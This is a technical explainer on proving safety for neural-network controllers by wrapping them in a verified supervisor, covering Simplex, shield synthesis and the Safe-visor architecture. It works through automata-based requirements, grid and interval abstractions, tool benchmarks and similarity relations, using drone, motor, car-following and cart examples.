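# Safety guarantees for learned controllers from output filtering and abstraction-based control

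## What the guarantee promises and where the method comes from

A learned controller is an unverified controller produced by training, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score). One way to use it where failure is dangerous is to run it inside a checked wrapper, a second piece of software that inspects every command the network proposes. The wrapper passes a command on only while a proof of safety still holds, and otherwise substitutes its own. The whole system then has a proved bound on the probability of an unsafe event, which the network alone lacks.

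In *Towards Safe AI*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper of this kind for a small four-rotor drone. A network trained in simulation steered the drone, which had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle along each of two horizontal axes for one minute. The wrapper guarantees that the probability of a violation within H time steps is at most η (eta), whatever the network commands.

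P(violation within H steps) ≤ η

For the drone, H was 600 steps, at ten steps a second, and η was 0.01 on each axis. The two axes have separate bounds, so the chance of straying on at least one of them could be as high as 0.02. The definition of η differs between two versions of the drone work. The earlier one, *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022), defines η as the largest tolerable probability of violation, while the 2023 version uses it for the smallest tolerable probability of success and so prints 0.99.

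The guarantee is limited to H steps because, with random disturbances, even an excellent controller fails eventually. If the chance of a violation were one in 100,000 at each step, it would be about 0.6 per cent over the drone's 600 steps, but a violation would be nearly certain over a full day at ten steps a second. A bound without a horizon would therefore usually be worthless, and a bound for one minute gives little assurance about an hour.

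The guarantee holds "whatever the network commands", so it applies even if the network is badly trained, buggy or malicious. For the same reason, it does not ensure that the drone does its job well. A wrapper that discarded every network command could also satisfy the guarantee, and in the hardware trials the supervisor let through fewer than one command in ten.

### States, commands and noise

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that is enough to predict what can happen next. Along one axis, the drone's state consists of its position and velocity relative to the vehicle. The command is the quantity the controller may choose, here the drone's acceleration, up to 2.5 metres per second squared in either direction. The network proposes a target position and velocity, a simple position controller turns these into an acceleration, and the wrapper checks the acceleration.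 The output is the quantity that the safety requirement constrains, here the relative position.

"Output" is easy to misread because it has three meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for whatever a network produces, which in control is the command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), uses it for what the sensors measure. In the work on wrappers, it means only the safety quantities.

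The computer controls the drone in discrete time steps. Every tenth of a second, it reads the state, chooses a command and sends it. The drone moves, and the computer reads the new state. This feedback loop makes safety harder to judge than the accuracy of a single prediction, because a slightly bad command leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, in which the next command may be worse.

Noise is the part of the motion that no command determines, such as the effect of a gust of air. The standard model for a system with both commands and noise is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of each possible next state depend only on the present state and the chosen command. The drone's model also includes the vehicle, which may accelerate by up to 0.6 metres per second squared on each axis. Zhong and colleagues treat the vehicle as an opponent that moves after seeing the drone's command,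 which turns the decision process into a stochastic game. The probability in the guarantee therefore comes only from the noise, and the proof uses the worst case for the vehicle's choices.

The guarantees apply only to mathematical models. Even the system that the papers call "concrete" or "original" is a model, and the drone's designers had to estimate the size of its noise from trials on their test bed. If the vehicle brakes harder than the model permits, or the gusts are more extreme than the assumed bell curve predicts, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the vehicle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid, and that slow perception can void a physical safety guarantee. Another survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), distinguishes guarantees that are formal under an abstraction, guarantees that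 are robust to bounded disturbances, and results observed on hardware, and objects to giving them all one unqualified safety label. The drone's bound is a formal guarantee, while its flights are separate and weaker evidence.

### Three routes to safety

The most direct route is to verify the network by proving that its output has a stated property for every input in some region. A network with such a proof needs no run-time interference and loses no performance to it. But the problem is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Tools have improved, though. The winner among the thirteen entrants in the 2026 verification competition computes linear bounds on the network's behaviour and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call network verification an open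 problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. Borderline verdicts can depend on rounding, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision, so their proofs are about a model of the network.

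Proving something about the network alone also doesn't show that the drone is safe, because safety depends on the loop formed by the network and the physics. A verifier has to chain together one copy of each for every time step, and its uncertainty tends to grow along the chain. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) sort the existing tools into two families. One pushes whole sets of possible states forward and loses too much precision. The other encodes the loop as a large optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and does not scale to large networks. Their own method splits the network and the physics into cases together and improves significantly on earlier tools, but they say the field's best solvers do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous machines.

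*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early attempts to analyse the network and its environment together often greatly overestimated the set of reachable states. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of set-based methods at controllers with hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of motion planners with millions intractable. It instead leaves the large planner unverified and puts a small, verified tracking controller underneath it.

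Another approach is to put safety into the training objective, so that the network loses score when it breaks the requirement. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some versions come with probabilistic guarantees, but object that these versions need a reward function that is easy to design, which many tasks lack. A penalty alone discourages violations but puts no bound on them. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic". For model-based reinforcement learning, they list safety that comes from additions such as barrier functions and safety filters, so this approach often relies on the next one. The drone's network also learned to fly in calmer air than it later met, because its designers left noise and disturbances out of the simulated training, which had trouble converging with them.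 Training for safety is still useful inside a wrapper, since a network that seldom proposes dangerous commands should have fewer of them rejected.

The third route is the wrapper, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, check in a single pass whether the result is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The proof that the result is correct does not depend on how the fast program works. As Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the result is therefore correct for every possible fast program, including a human being who sorts by hand.

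The check is harder for a physical machine, because often nobody can say whether a command is "correct", only whether the machine can still recover from the state it leads to. But the supervisor still needs no knowledge of the network, because it examines each command in the machine's current state and never has to predict what the network would have done in other states. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) even allows a controller that behaves differently at different times in the same state, provided its commands lie within the range that the supervisor can handle.

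The wrapper instead needs a model, because the supervisor has to work out where a command may lead. It also needs to know the system's state. The Safe-visor papers on the drone assume that the wrapper can read the full state at every step. On the test bed, a motion-capture system supplied position and velocity, but a drone outdoors does not have such a system. The wrapper also needs a fallback, a verified controller that can take over at once. *Physical AI* and *Towards Safe World Models* both stress that an alarm is no substitute for this fallback.

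The difficulty of the safety proof therefore depends on the machine's physics rather than on the network. A network with a thousand times as many weights makes the proof no harder, but a few more state variables can make it impossible, because the computation needed to find a fallback on a finite model grows exponentially with their number. Wrapping suits machines whose motion is simple and well understood, even when the software that steers them is complex and poorly understood.

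### Where the method comes from

The earliest predecessor is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and had nothing to do with machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to replace control software without shutting down. The usual protection against faults was to run several copies of a program and take a majority vote, which created what they called the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the others outvote them, while upgrading a majority lets a single bug bring down the system. They proposed letting redundant controllers differ, provided each met the same requirements. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the idea its best-known form, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as switching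 between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Sha's favourite practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller is meant to stay within the region that a second controller, derived from the older 747, can stabilise.

Shields came from the verification of digital hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers designs that are too complex to verify in full, or that come from a supplier who keeps the source code secret. Its example is a traffic-light controller that may use sensor data, time of day and weather, but must never show green to both roads at once. The method automatically constructs a small component that monitors the controller's signals and corrects them without delay, only when necessary and as little as possible, so there is no need to prove that the controller itself obeys the rule. The construction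 uses only the few critical rules, so it works for any controller. But it assumes a system with finitely many states, and a drone's position is continuous.

The extension to continuous systems came from work that involved no untrusted controller. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016; journal version 2017) studies decision processes with infinitely many states and a measure of distance between outputs. The probability of a violation generally can't be calculated exactly for such processes, so the paper shows how to design a controller on a simpler model and transfer it to the full one with known bounds on the error. These bounds limit both how far the two models' outputs may drift apart and how much their probabilities may differ, and a designer can loosen one bound to tighten the other.

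The Safe-visor architecture combined these lines of work between 2019 and 2023. Its name joins "safety advisor", its term for the fallback controller, with "supervisor". Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo first presented it in 2019, taking the idea of a sandbox from computer security, where untrusted programs run behind a tightly guarded interface. That version handled random noise, which earlier sandboxes for controllers did not, but its only requirement was that the system stay inside a fixed safe set. Its calculation also replaced the continuous states with a finite grid without accounting for the error this introduces, so only experiments could support the stated probability. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) accounted for this error using the similarity relations of Haesaert and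 colleagues, and allowed requirements that depend on the order of events. The drone papers of 2022 and 2023 then added the opponent.

In the original Simplex design, both controllers can carry out the task, but one does it better. Safe-visor leaves the task to the network and uses the fallback controller only to minimize the probability of a violation.

### The parts of the wrapper

The wrapped system has four parts. The plant is the machine being controlled. The network reads the plant's state and proposes a command. The fallback controller, computed before the flight, has a safe command ready for the same moment. At every step, the supervisor sends the plant either the network's command or the fallback's.

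The supervisor and the fallback rely on an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states. For the drone, it has 2,001 states on each axis, few enough for a computer to check them all and find the safest command in each. The real drone is rarely exactly in one of those states, so a result about the abstraction can't be applied to the drone without first establishing how the two are related.

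The central idea of the method is that the wrapper controls the real output indirectly, by controlling the abstraction's output and keeping the real one close to it. During the flight, the supervisor tracks a simplified drone in software, in step with the real one. When the fallback is in charge, it chooses a command for the simplified drone, and a fixed rule translates this into a command for the real drone that also corrects any gap between the two. The designers prove in advance a limit on the gap that holds with at least a stated probability at each step. For the drone, this limit was just under seven centimetres. While that limit holds, keeping the simplified drone within 43 centimetres of the vehicle on an axis keeps the real one within 50.

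The network does not take the simplified drone into account, and its commands arrive without any such correction. Before accepting a command, the supervisor therefore has to find a command for the simplified drone that keeps the pair together. It also has to confirm that the risk over the whole horizon, including the steps already taken, stays within η. If the simplified drone cannot follow, the supervisor rejects the network's command even if it is harmless, because the proof would no longer apply from the next step onward.

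## Writing the requirement and building a finite model

To compute a fallback controller, a designer needs the requirement in a form a computer can check at each step, and the machine's physics as a finite table of probabilities. Designers usually write the requirement as an automaton and model the physics with a grid of cells.

### From a sentence to an automaton

The drone's requirement, to stay within half a metre of the vehicle, is simple because each output can be checked on its own. Many requirements also depend on what happened earlier. In their 2021 Safe-visor paper, Zhong and colleagues control an electric motor whose speed must stay between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second for seven minutes. If the speed ever enters an inner band, from 1.875π to 2.125π, it must stay between 1.75π and 2.25π from then on. A speed of 1.6π is therefore acceptable only if the motor has not yet entered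 the inner band, which cannot be determined from its present speed and current.

A deterministic finite automaton supplies the missing memory. It has a finite set of states (one of them the starting state), a finite set of labels, a rule τ that gives the next state for every state and label, and a set of accepting states. A labelling function L gives each of the machine's outputs one label, which divides the continuous range of outputs into a few regions. Three states are enough for the motor: inner band not yet reached, inner band reached, and requirement broken. At every step, the computer labels the new output and uses τ to update the automaton's state.

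The designer then combines machine and automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (x, q) of a machine state x and an automaton state q. When the machine moves to x′, the automaton moves to

q′ = τ(q, L(h(x′))),

where h(x′) is the output in the new state. The requirement was about a whole history, but in the product it is only about whether the pair reaches an accepting q. Two pairs with the same x and different q can call for different commands. The fallback controller is therefore a table with an entry for every pair at every time step, and the wrapper has to keep q up to date from the real output while the machine runs.

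### Requirements that a finite run can fulfil or break

For some requirements, a finite run can establish that the requirement is met but never that it is violated. If a robot has to reach a dock, a run that has reached it is a good prefix, because nothing that happens later can undo the success. For other requirements, a finite run can establish only a violation. If a motor has to stay within its band, a run that leaves the band even once is a bad prefix, whatever the motor does afterwards.

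Zhong and colleagues build the automaton to accept good prefixes in the first case and bad prefixes in the second, so they bound the probability from opposite sides:

P(automaton accepts within H steps) ≥ 1 − η, if a finite run can fulfil the requirement

P(automaton accepts within H steps) ≤ η, if a finite run can break it

The word "accept" can mislead here, because an accepting state means success in the first line and failure in the second. A run that reaches the horizon without acceptance therefore counts as a failure when the requirement is to reach something, and as a success when it is to avoid something. To keep calculation errors on the safe side, the designer needs an underestimate of the probability of acceptance in the first case and an overestimate in the second.

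A finite run cannot show whether a system meets a requirement such as "return to the charging station again and again". *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) handles such requirements with automata that accept or reject a run based on which states it visits infinitely often. A wrapper with a finite horizon does not need these automata.

### Noise or an opponent

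Gusts, rough ground and other vehicles all disturb the machine, and the model must treat each one as either noise or an opponent. Noise follows a probability distribution, and in this line of work its value at each step is independent of earlier steps. An opponent can pick any value in a given range, so the guarantee must hold even if it picks the worst one at every step.

Two of the Safe-visor examples involve a vehicle that the machine has to follow, but they model that vehicle differently. The two-car example below models the leader's changes of speed as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. Under this model, there is less than a one in three million chance that the leader slows by at least 0.5 (five standard deviations) more than expected in one step. Real drivers brake hard more often than that. The drone example models the vehicle as an opponent, so its bound covers any driving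 within the stated limit on acceleration.

In *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) developed the game method that the Safe-visor fallback adapts. As in the drone's model, the opponent moves second. They point out that the opponent need not be rational in reality, since the rule is meant to make the bound hold however the disturbance arises. The fixed order also keeps the controller simple, because a controller that moves first can use one definite command for each state. If both sides chose simultaneously, the best strategy might have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

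An adversarial disturbance lowers the probability of success that the designer can guarantee and lengthens the computation. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which compares tools for stochastic models, includes a robot that has to reach a square target without entering a square obstacle. With noise alone, the tool AMYTISS found a best probability of 0.81. Adding a disturbance of up to half a unit per step reduced this to 0.64. The run time rose from 2.5 to 14.6 seconds because the tool then had to check each command against each possible disturbance.

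Modeling a disturbance as noise is less demanding, but the designer has to get the distribution right, including the assumption that the noise is independent from step to step. A gust that lasts for a second pushes the drone the same way for ten steps in a row, which independent noise almost never does. Anything with intentions of its own is better modeled as an opponent, as long as the opponent's range of actions is realistic, because if the range is too wide, there may be no controller that can win.

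### Cutting the state space into cells

The basic construction has five steps. Zhong and colleagues carry them out as follows for the motor, whose state consists of its speed and current.

1. Bound the region. They keep speeds from 1.5π to 2.5π and currents from 0 to 2.4.
2. Cut the region into cells. Forty intervals on each axis give 1,600 cells. They also cut the range of voltages, from 0 to 9, into 40 commands.
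3. Pick a representative point in each cell, usually its centre.
4. Compute the transition matrix. For each representative point and each command, the equations give the next state without noise. The noise spreads probability around that state, and the share that lands in each cell is one entry of the matrix.
5. Send the remaining probability, which lands outside the region, to a sink. This is one extra state that the model can never leave, and it brings the total to 1,601.

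The sink has to count as failure because the model contains no information about what happens outside the region. Abate and colleagues therefore treat every exit as a step into a forbidden area. This is accurate for the motor, because the region is exactly what the requirement allows. When the state includes variables that the requirement ignores, however, it can count acceptable runs as failures. In one of their heating problems, the requirement limits two temperatures to within half a degree of 20 °C, while the grid also needs bounds on two others. If one of those others drifts out of its bounds, the run counts as a failure even if both restricted temperatures stay within their limits.

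The boundaries of the requirement can also cut through a cell. Nazeri and colleagues label a cell "in the target" only if all of its points are in the target, and "outside the target" only if none are. A cell that crosses the boundary gets neither label and can't help prove anything about the target, so it is worth placing cell edges on the requirement's boundaries.

The drawback of a grid is its growth. With κ intervals on each of n axes there are κⁿ cells, and the matrix has an entry for every starting cell, every destination and every command, which makes about κ²ⁿ entries per command. For 100 intervals per axis, 20 commands and 8 bytes per entry, the full matrix grows like this:

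| State variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.5 MB |
| 2 | 10,000 | 15 GB |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 149,000 GB |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 1.5 billion GB |

A drone that moves in three dimensions has at least six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The drone's designers avoided modeling them all together by treating each horizontal axis as a separate system with two variables, position and velocity.

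### Two cars

The running example of Zhong and colleagues is a car that has to control its distance from a leader. The state consists of the gap g, the follower's speed v and the leader's speed w. The command u acts on the follower and lies between −8 and 8, and ς is a random number drawn from the standard bell curve at each step:

g′ = g − 0.15v + 0.15w − 0.03u + 0.006ς

v′ = 0.6v + u

w′ = 0.6w + 0.1ς

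The output is the gap. Within eight steps it has to reach the band from 0 to 3 and then stay there for three steps, and it must never leave the range from 0 to 10. The designers tolerate a failure probability η of 0.1.

Three labels are enough: one for gaps above 3 and up to 10, one for gaps from 0 to 3, and one for everything else. The automaton counts consecutive gaps in the band. The first moves it out of its starting state, and three more in a row move it to the accepting state. A gap below 0 or above 10 permanently ends the attempt. The horizon can set the eight-step deadline, so the automaton doesn't have to count those steps.

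To write the automaton, the designer must also decide something that the English sentence leaves open. If the gap enters the band and drifts out again at 3.1, the rule τ must contain either an arrow back to the starting state, which permits another attempt, or an arrow to a dead end, which forbids it. A finite run can fulfil the requirement, so the calculation counts a run as a success from the moment the automaton accepts, and the guarantee does not cover a collision after that.

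A direct grid with cells of width 0.1 on all three variables, each from 0 to 10, has a million cells. With 20 commands, storing every entry of the matrix, including the zeros, takes about 149,000 GB. In one step, the noise can spread almost all the probability over only a dozen or so cells, so a program that stored only those entries and sent the rest of the probability to the sink would need a few gigabytes. Even so, three variables are close to the limit for an ordinary computer at this resolution.

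Zhong and colleagues reduce the model before cutting it up. They use balanced truncation, a standard technique that keeps the combinations of state variables that commands influence strongly and that show strongly in the output. Only one variable, z, survives, and it stands in for the gap:

z′ = z + 0.3469û + 0.0159ς

Here û is the command for the simplified model. The range from 0 to 10 now gives 100 cells and a sink. The 101 × 101 × 20 entries, at 8 bytes each, take about 1.55 MB.

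With one variable, a row of the matrix is easy to work out by hand. Suppose z is at 2.55, the centre of the cell from 2.5 to 2.6, and the command is 0.135. Before noise, the equation gives a next value of about 2.597, just short of the next cell. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0159, so z stays in its cell with probability 0.58 and moves to the next one with probability 0.42. All other entries in the row are practically zero. With a smaller command of 0.045, the finite model stays in the same cell about 98 per cent of the time, although the real car would creep forward. The proof has to account for this rounding error, which can reach half a cell at each step.

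The reduction makes the model follow the real car less closely. The designers prove that the real gap stays within ε = 0.7984 of the simplified one, with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.01 per step. To be sure that the real gap is between 0 and 3, the simplified gap therefore has to be between about 0.80 and 2.20. The target shrinks from a width of 3 to about 1.4, or from 30 cells to 14. Most of this loss probably comes from discarding the speeds and not from the grid, since rounding contributes at most 0.05 in a single step.

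The loss matters in this example. The designers restrict û to between −0.3 and 0.3, which leaves most of the follower's real command range for keeping the two models close but limits z to moving about 0.1 per step. Although the real gap starts at 2.5, already inside the target, the simplified gap starts at 2.55, outside the narrowed target, and needs about four of the eight steps allowed to get in. Over those eight steps, a δ of 0.01 can also add up to 7.7 per cent, most of the 10 per cent that η permits.

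The designers tested the wrapper with an unverified controller that picked commands at random. On its own, this controller met the requirement in 56 per cent of 100,000 simulated runs. With the wrapper, the success rate was at least the guaranteed 90 per cent, and the supervisor still accepted 27 per cent of the random commands.

How far a model can shrink depends on its structure. The two-car model is easy to shrink because its output is one number and the two speeds decay quickly, by 40 per cent at every step. A model of a machine with several independent outputs needs at least as many variables as outputs.

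### Intervals and factored models

A grid with representative points treats every state in a cell as if it were at the centre, so the designer has to bound the resulting error separately. An interval Markov decision process accounts for this error in its transition probabilities. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) describe the standard construction in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*. For each pair of cells and each command, the model records the smallest and largest probabilities of moving from a point in the first cell to the second. The controller then has to cope with the worst probabilities within those bounds, as if an opponent chose them at every step.

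This makes the link to the real system simple, because the real state is always in the model's current cell. The wrapper can look up that cell and apply the command listed there. But the designer stores two matrices instead of one, and the result is pessimistic because the opponent may combine the worst probability for one destination with the worst for another, even if no single point in the cell produces both.

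Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the memory an interval model needs by storing the probabilities for each axis separately. If the noise is independent across axes, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities of landing in its interval on each axis. With n axes, κ intervals per axis, and a set A of commands, a full interval model stores 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers, and the factored one stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|. In their experiments with six and seven state variables, existing methods gave trivial bounds, while the factored model gave guaranteed probabilities above 0.95.

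The saving in practice is smaller than the formulas suggest, because good programs already skip the zeros. The largest example in Nazeri and colleagues is a robot with four state variables and 30 intervals on each, or 810,000 cells. The formulas predict a factored model 6,750 times smaller than the full one, but the measured sizes were 3.4 GB and 80 GB, a factor of about 24. For a three-variable vehicle with 125,000 cells, the measured factor was 15. The saving was still enough to fit the robot model on an 18 GB laptop, which could not hold the full model. Nazeri and colleagues estimated the probabilities from samples, but the same storage argument applies when the equations are known.

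The two-car model violates the independence condition because the same random number ς changes both the gap and the leader's speed. Nazeri and colleagues note that a change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence. Here, replacing g by g − 0.06w removes the noise from the first variable. But the gap then depends on two coordinates, so the edges of the target run diagonally through the cells, and many more cells lie on a boundary.

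### What current tools can handle

The 2025 report by Abate and colleagues is the most recent competition report comparing tools for stochastic models. The proceedings of the next competition, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), have no report on such models. Four of the tools in the 2025 report build finite models and compute controllers on them.

SySCoRe 2.0, a MATLAB toolbox, reduces the model, cuts it into cells and bounds the distance with ε and δ, as in the two-car example. IMPaCT, written in C++, builds ordinary interval models, and IntervalMDP.jl, written in Julia, can build factored ones. AMYTISS builds a finite model with single probabilities and can recompute matrix entries as needed, which saves memory but takes more time.

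| Tool | Problem | Cells or states | Time | Memory | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySCoRe 2.0 | Heating, 7 variables reduced to 2 | 9 million | 71 seconds | 5.3 GB | up to 0.973 |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Heating, 7 variables | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | 0.8 GB | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Vehicle, 7 variables | 157,500 | 31 hours | 3.0 GB | 0 |
| IMPaCT | Vehicle, 3 variables | 7,938 | 52 minutes | about 10 GB | not given |
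| AMYTISS | Vehicle, 3 variables | not given | 5.6 minutes | not given | about 0.99 |

The two heating rows show how much model reduction can achieve. The requirement in both was to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. SySCoRe 2.0 divided a model reduced to two variables into 9 million cells, so the cells were very fine. IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells for all seven variables, which left only 8 to 15 intervals on each axis. The comparison isn't exact, because Abate and colleagues found that teams had used different equations for this benchmark.

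Other comparisons in the report need similar care. The teams ran their tools on different computers, and the tools do not all compute the same quantity. On the patrol robot without an opponent, AMYTISS found a probability of 0.81, while IntervalMDP.jl guaranteed more than 0.99 on average. They probably differ because the benchmark allows unlimited time, while AMYTISS computes over a limited number of steps. AMYTISS's figures also describe the finite model, so a designer has to add an error bound before applying them to the continuous one.

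Nonlinear equations also increase computation time. SySCoRe 2.0 took 53 minutes on an oscillator with two variables and 360,000 cells, because it first had to approximate the nonlinear dynamics with many linear pieces. It took 11 seconds on a linear delivery problem with 160,000 cells.

The tools also accept different requirements. SySCoRe 2.0 works with general automata, as long as a finite run can fulfil the requirement. IMPaCT does not use automata. In the delivery problem, a robot has to deliver a package and fetch it again if it gets lost on the way. The IMPaCT team built two controllers for this problem and switched between them according to whether the robot held the package, in effect tracking the automaton's state by hand. Automata with more states take more computing time. When the SySCoRe team increased the automaton for the seven-variable heating problem from 8 to 12 states, the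 computing time rose from 71 to 777 seconds, an outlier that they want to investigate. For the four-variable version, it rose only from 40 to 60 seconds.

### Signs of a poor grid

A low guaranteed probability can mean that the machine is unsafe or that the grid is too coarse to prove it safe. Interval models offer a direct way to tell which, because they give an upper bound as well as a lower one. If both bounds are low, the controller can't meet the requirement. The result is inconclusive if the lower bound is near 0 and the upper bound is near 1. This happened with the seven-variable heating problem, where the bounds were more than 99.99 percentage points apart after 2.2 hours of computation.

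The same problem can affect an average. In an anaesthesia benchmark in the report by Abate and colleagues, the guaranteed probability was 99.98 per cent in the best cell but averaged 34 per cent, with an average gap of 66 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds. The upper bound was therefore close to 100 per cent in almost every cell, so the low average guarantee reflects the grid of 4,800 cells rather than any proven danger to the patient.

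A bound of exactly zero is usually caused by the labels. The bound for the seven-variable vehicle in the table was zero because no cell fitted entirely inside the target, so no state of the model could count as having reached it. Checking the labels before the 31-hour computation would have revealed this. With representative points, the corresponding check is to compare 2ε with the width of the target. In the two-car example, an ε of 1.5 would have left no target.

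Refining the grid is another test. For the motor, Zhong and colleagues increased the grid from 10 to 60 intervals per axis, and ε fell from 0.50 to 0.076, almost in proportion to the cell width. The number of states rose from 101 to 3,601, and the supervisor's average time per decision roughly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds. If halving the cell width barely improves the guarantee, the designer should look for the loss elsewhere, such as in the model reduction or in an opponent with too wide a range.

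A region that is too small also lowers the guarantee, because too much probability goes to the sink. The loss is greatest for starting states near the edge, and moving the edge outwards reduces it. But if the number of cells stays the same, a larger region has wider cells, which can reduce accuracy in the middle.

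## Proving that the real output stays close to the abstract one

To apply a probability computed on the grid to the concrete system, the designer has to prove that the abstract and concrete outputs stay close whatever the fallback controller commands. The proof uses the similarity relation of Haesaert and colleagues, which the Safe-visor papers call an approximate probabilistic relation. This relation is a set of pairs, each matching a concrete state x with an abstract state x̂.

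### The three conditions

A set of pairs is an approximate probabilistic relation with bounds ε and δ if it meets three conditions:

1. Matched states have close outputs: ‖h(x) − ĥ(x̂)‖ ≤ ε for every pair in the set, where h and ĥ give the outputs of the two systems.
2. Matched states tend to stay matched. For every pair in the set and every abstract command û, there is a concrete command u such that the next pair (x′, x̂′) is also in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
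3. The two initial states are matched.

A run therefore starts with a matched pair, and each step keeps the pair matched except with probability δ. While the pair stays matched, the outputs differ by at most ε.

δ is not the probability of an accident. A machine whose state no longer matches the abstract one may still be perfectly safe, but the proof has stopped covering it, so the calculation counts the run as a failure. For the same reason, as Haesaert and colleagues point out, the bound holds whatever the controller does after the match is lost.

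The second condition requires every abstract command to have a concrete counterpart, but a concrete command may have no abstract one. This one-way requirement is enough for the fallback, which always chooses an abstract command first.

The interface function ν picks the concrete command, u = ν(x, x̂, û). If the model includes an opponent, the interface cannot use the opponent's current move, because the opponent moves second. In *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) also proved the converse for systems without probabilities: if an interface works for every abstract controller, the corresponding relation must hold.

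### A cart on a line

Suppose a cart at position x moves by its command u at each step, plus some random noise w:

x′ = x + u + w

The abstract cart can only be at multiples of 0.1. It moves by û, receives the same noise, and then jumps to the nearest multiple of 0.1. This rounding changes its position by some r of at most 0.05 in either direction:

x̂′ = x̂ + û + w + r

The interface passes on the abstract command and removes half of the gap between the carts:

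u = û − 0.5(x − x̂)

Writing e for the gap x − x̂ and subtracting one equation from the other gives

e′ = 0.5e − r

If the gap is at most 0.1, the next gap is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. All pairs of positions up to 0.1 apart therefore form a relation with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If there is a wall at 1, the designer puts the abstract cart's wall at 0.9. The real cart then cannot go past 1 as long as the abstract cart stays within 0.9.

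For example, suppose the abstract cart is at 0.50, the real one is at 0.58, and the abstract command is 0.10. The interface sends the real cart a command of 0.06. If the noise is 0.013, the real cart arrives at 0.653. The abstract cart arrives at 0.613, which is rounded to 0.60, so the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.053.

Without the correction, rounding errors could add up to a gap of 1 after twenty steps. This cart could remove the whole gap at each step, which would reduce ε to 0.05. Machines with inertia usually can't do this, because a force changes their speed first and their position later.

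The correction uses some of the motor's range. If the motor can move the real cart by at most 0.3 per step, the fallback must plan moves of at most 0.25, because the interface may need the remaining 0.05 for the correction.

A real position of 0.58 is within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.6, so it could match either. The wrapper therefore can't work out the abstract position from the real one and has to keep simulating the abstract cart. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for systems without probabilities, this simulation matters only when cells overlap like this. If every real state matches exactly one abstract state, the wrapper can just look it up, as in an interval model.

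### Coupling and shared noise

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but δ can still be zero because both carts receive the same noise. A rare, enormous gust moves them equally far, so it does not affect the gap between them.

The general technique is called coupling. The concrete and abstract systems each have their own probability distribution over next states, but the second condition is about the probability of a pair of next states, one from each system, so it requires a joint distribution. This joint distribution must preserve each system's own distribution, but the designer can choose how the two random outcomes depend on each other.

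Suppose an abstract cart moves right with probability 0.50 and a concrete one with probability 0.51. If they use separate random numbers, their moves differ about half the time. If they instead share one random number between 0 and 1, and the abstract cart moves right when it is below 0.50 and the concrete cart when it is below 0.51, their moves differ only 1 per cent of the time. Each cart still moves right with the correct probability. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) describes δ as the amount of probability that cannot be coupled into the relation, which is 1 per cent here if the relation requires both carts to move the same way.

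The abstract cart exists only in software, so it is easy to give it the same noise as the real cart. After each step, the wrapper reads the real cart's new position x′, computes the noise as w = x′ − x − u, and applies it to the abstract cart. When the new state does not determine the noise uniquely, the refined controller of Haesaert and colleagues draws the next abstract state at random from the coupling, given the newly observed real state.

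This calculation also includes errors in the model as part of w. If the real cart has friction that the model leaves out, w includes the effect of that friction, and the wrapper copies it to the abstract cart. The two carts stay close, but w no longer has the distribution that the designer used to calculate the abstract cart's chance of hitting its wall. A small gap between the carts during operation is therefore not evidence that the noise model is right.

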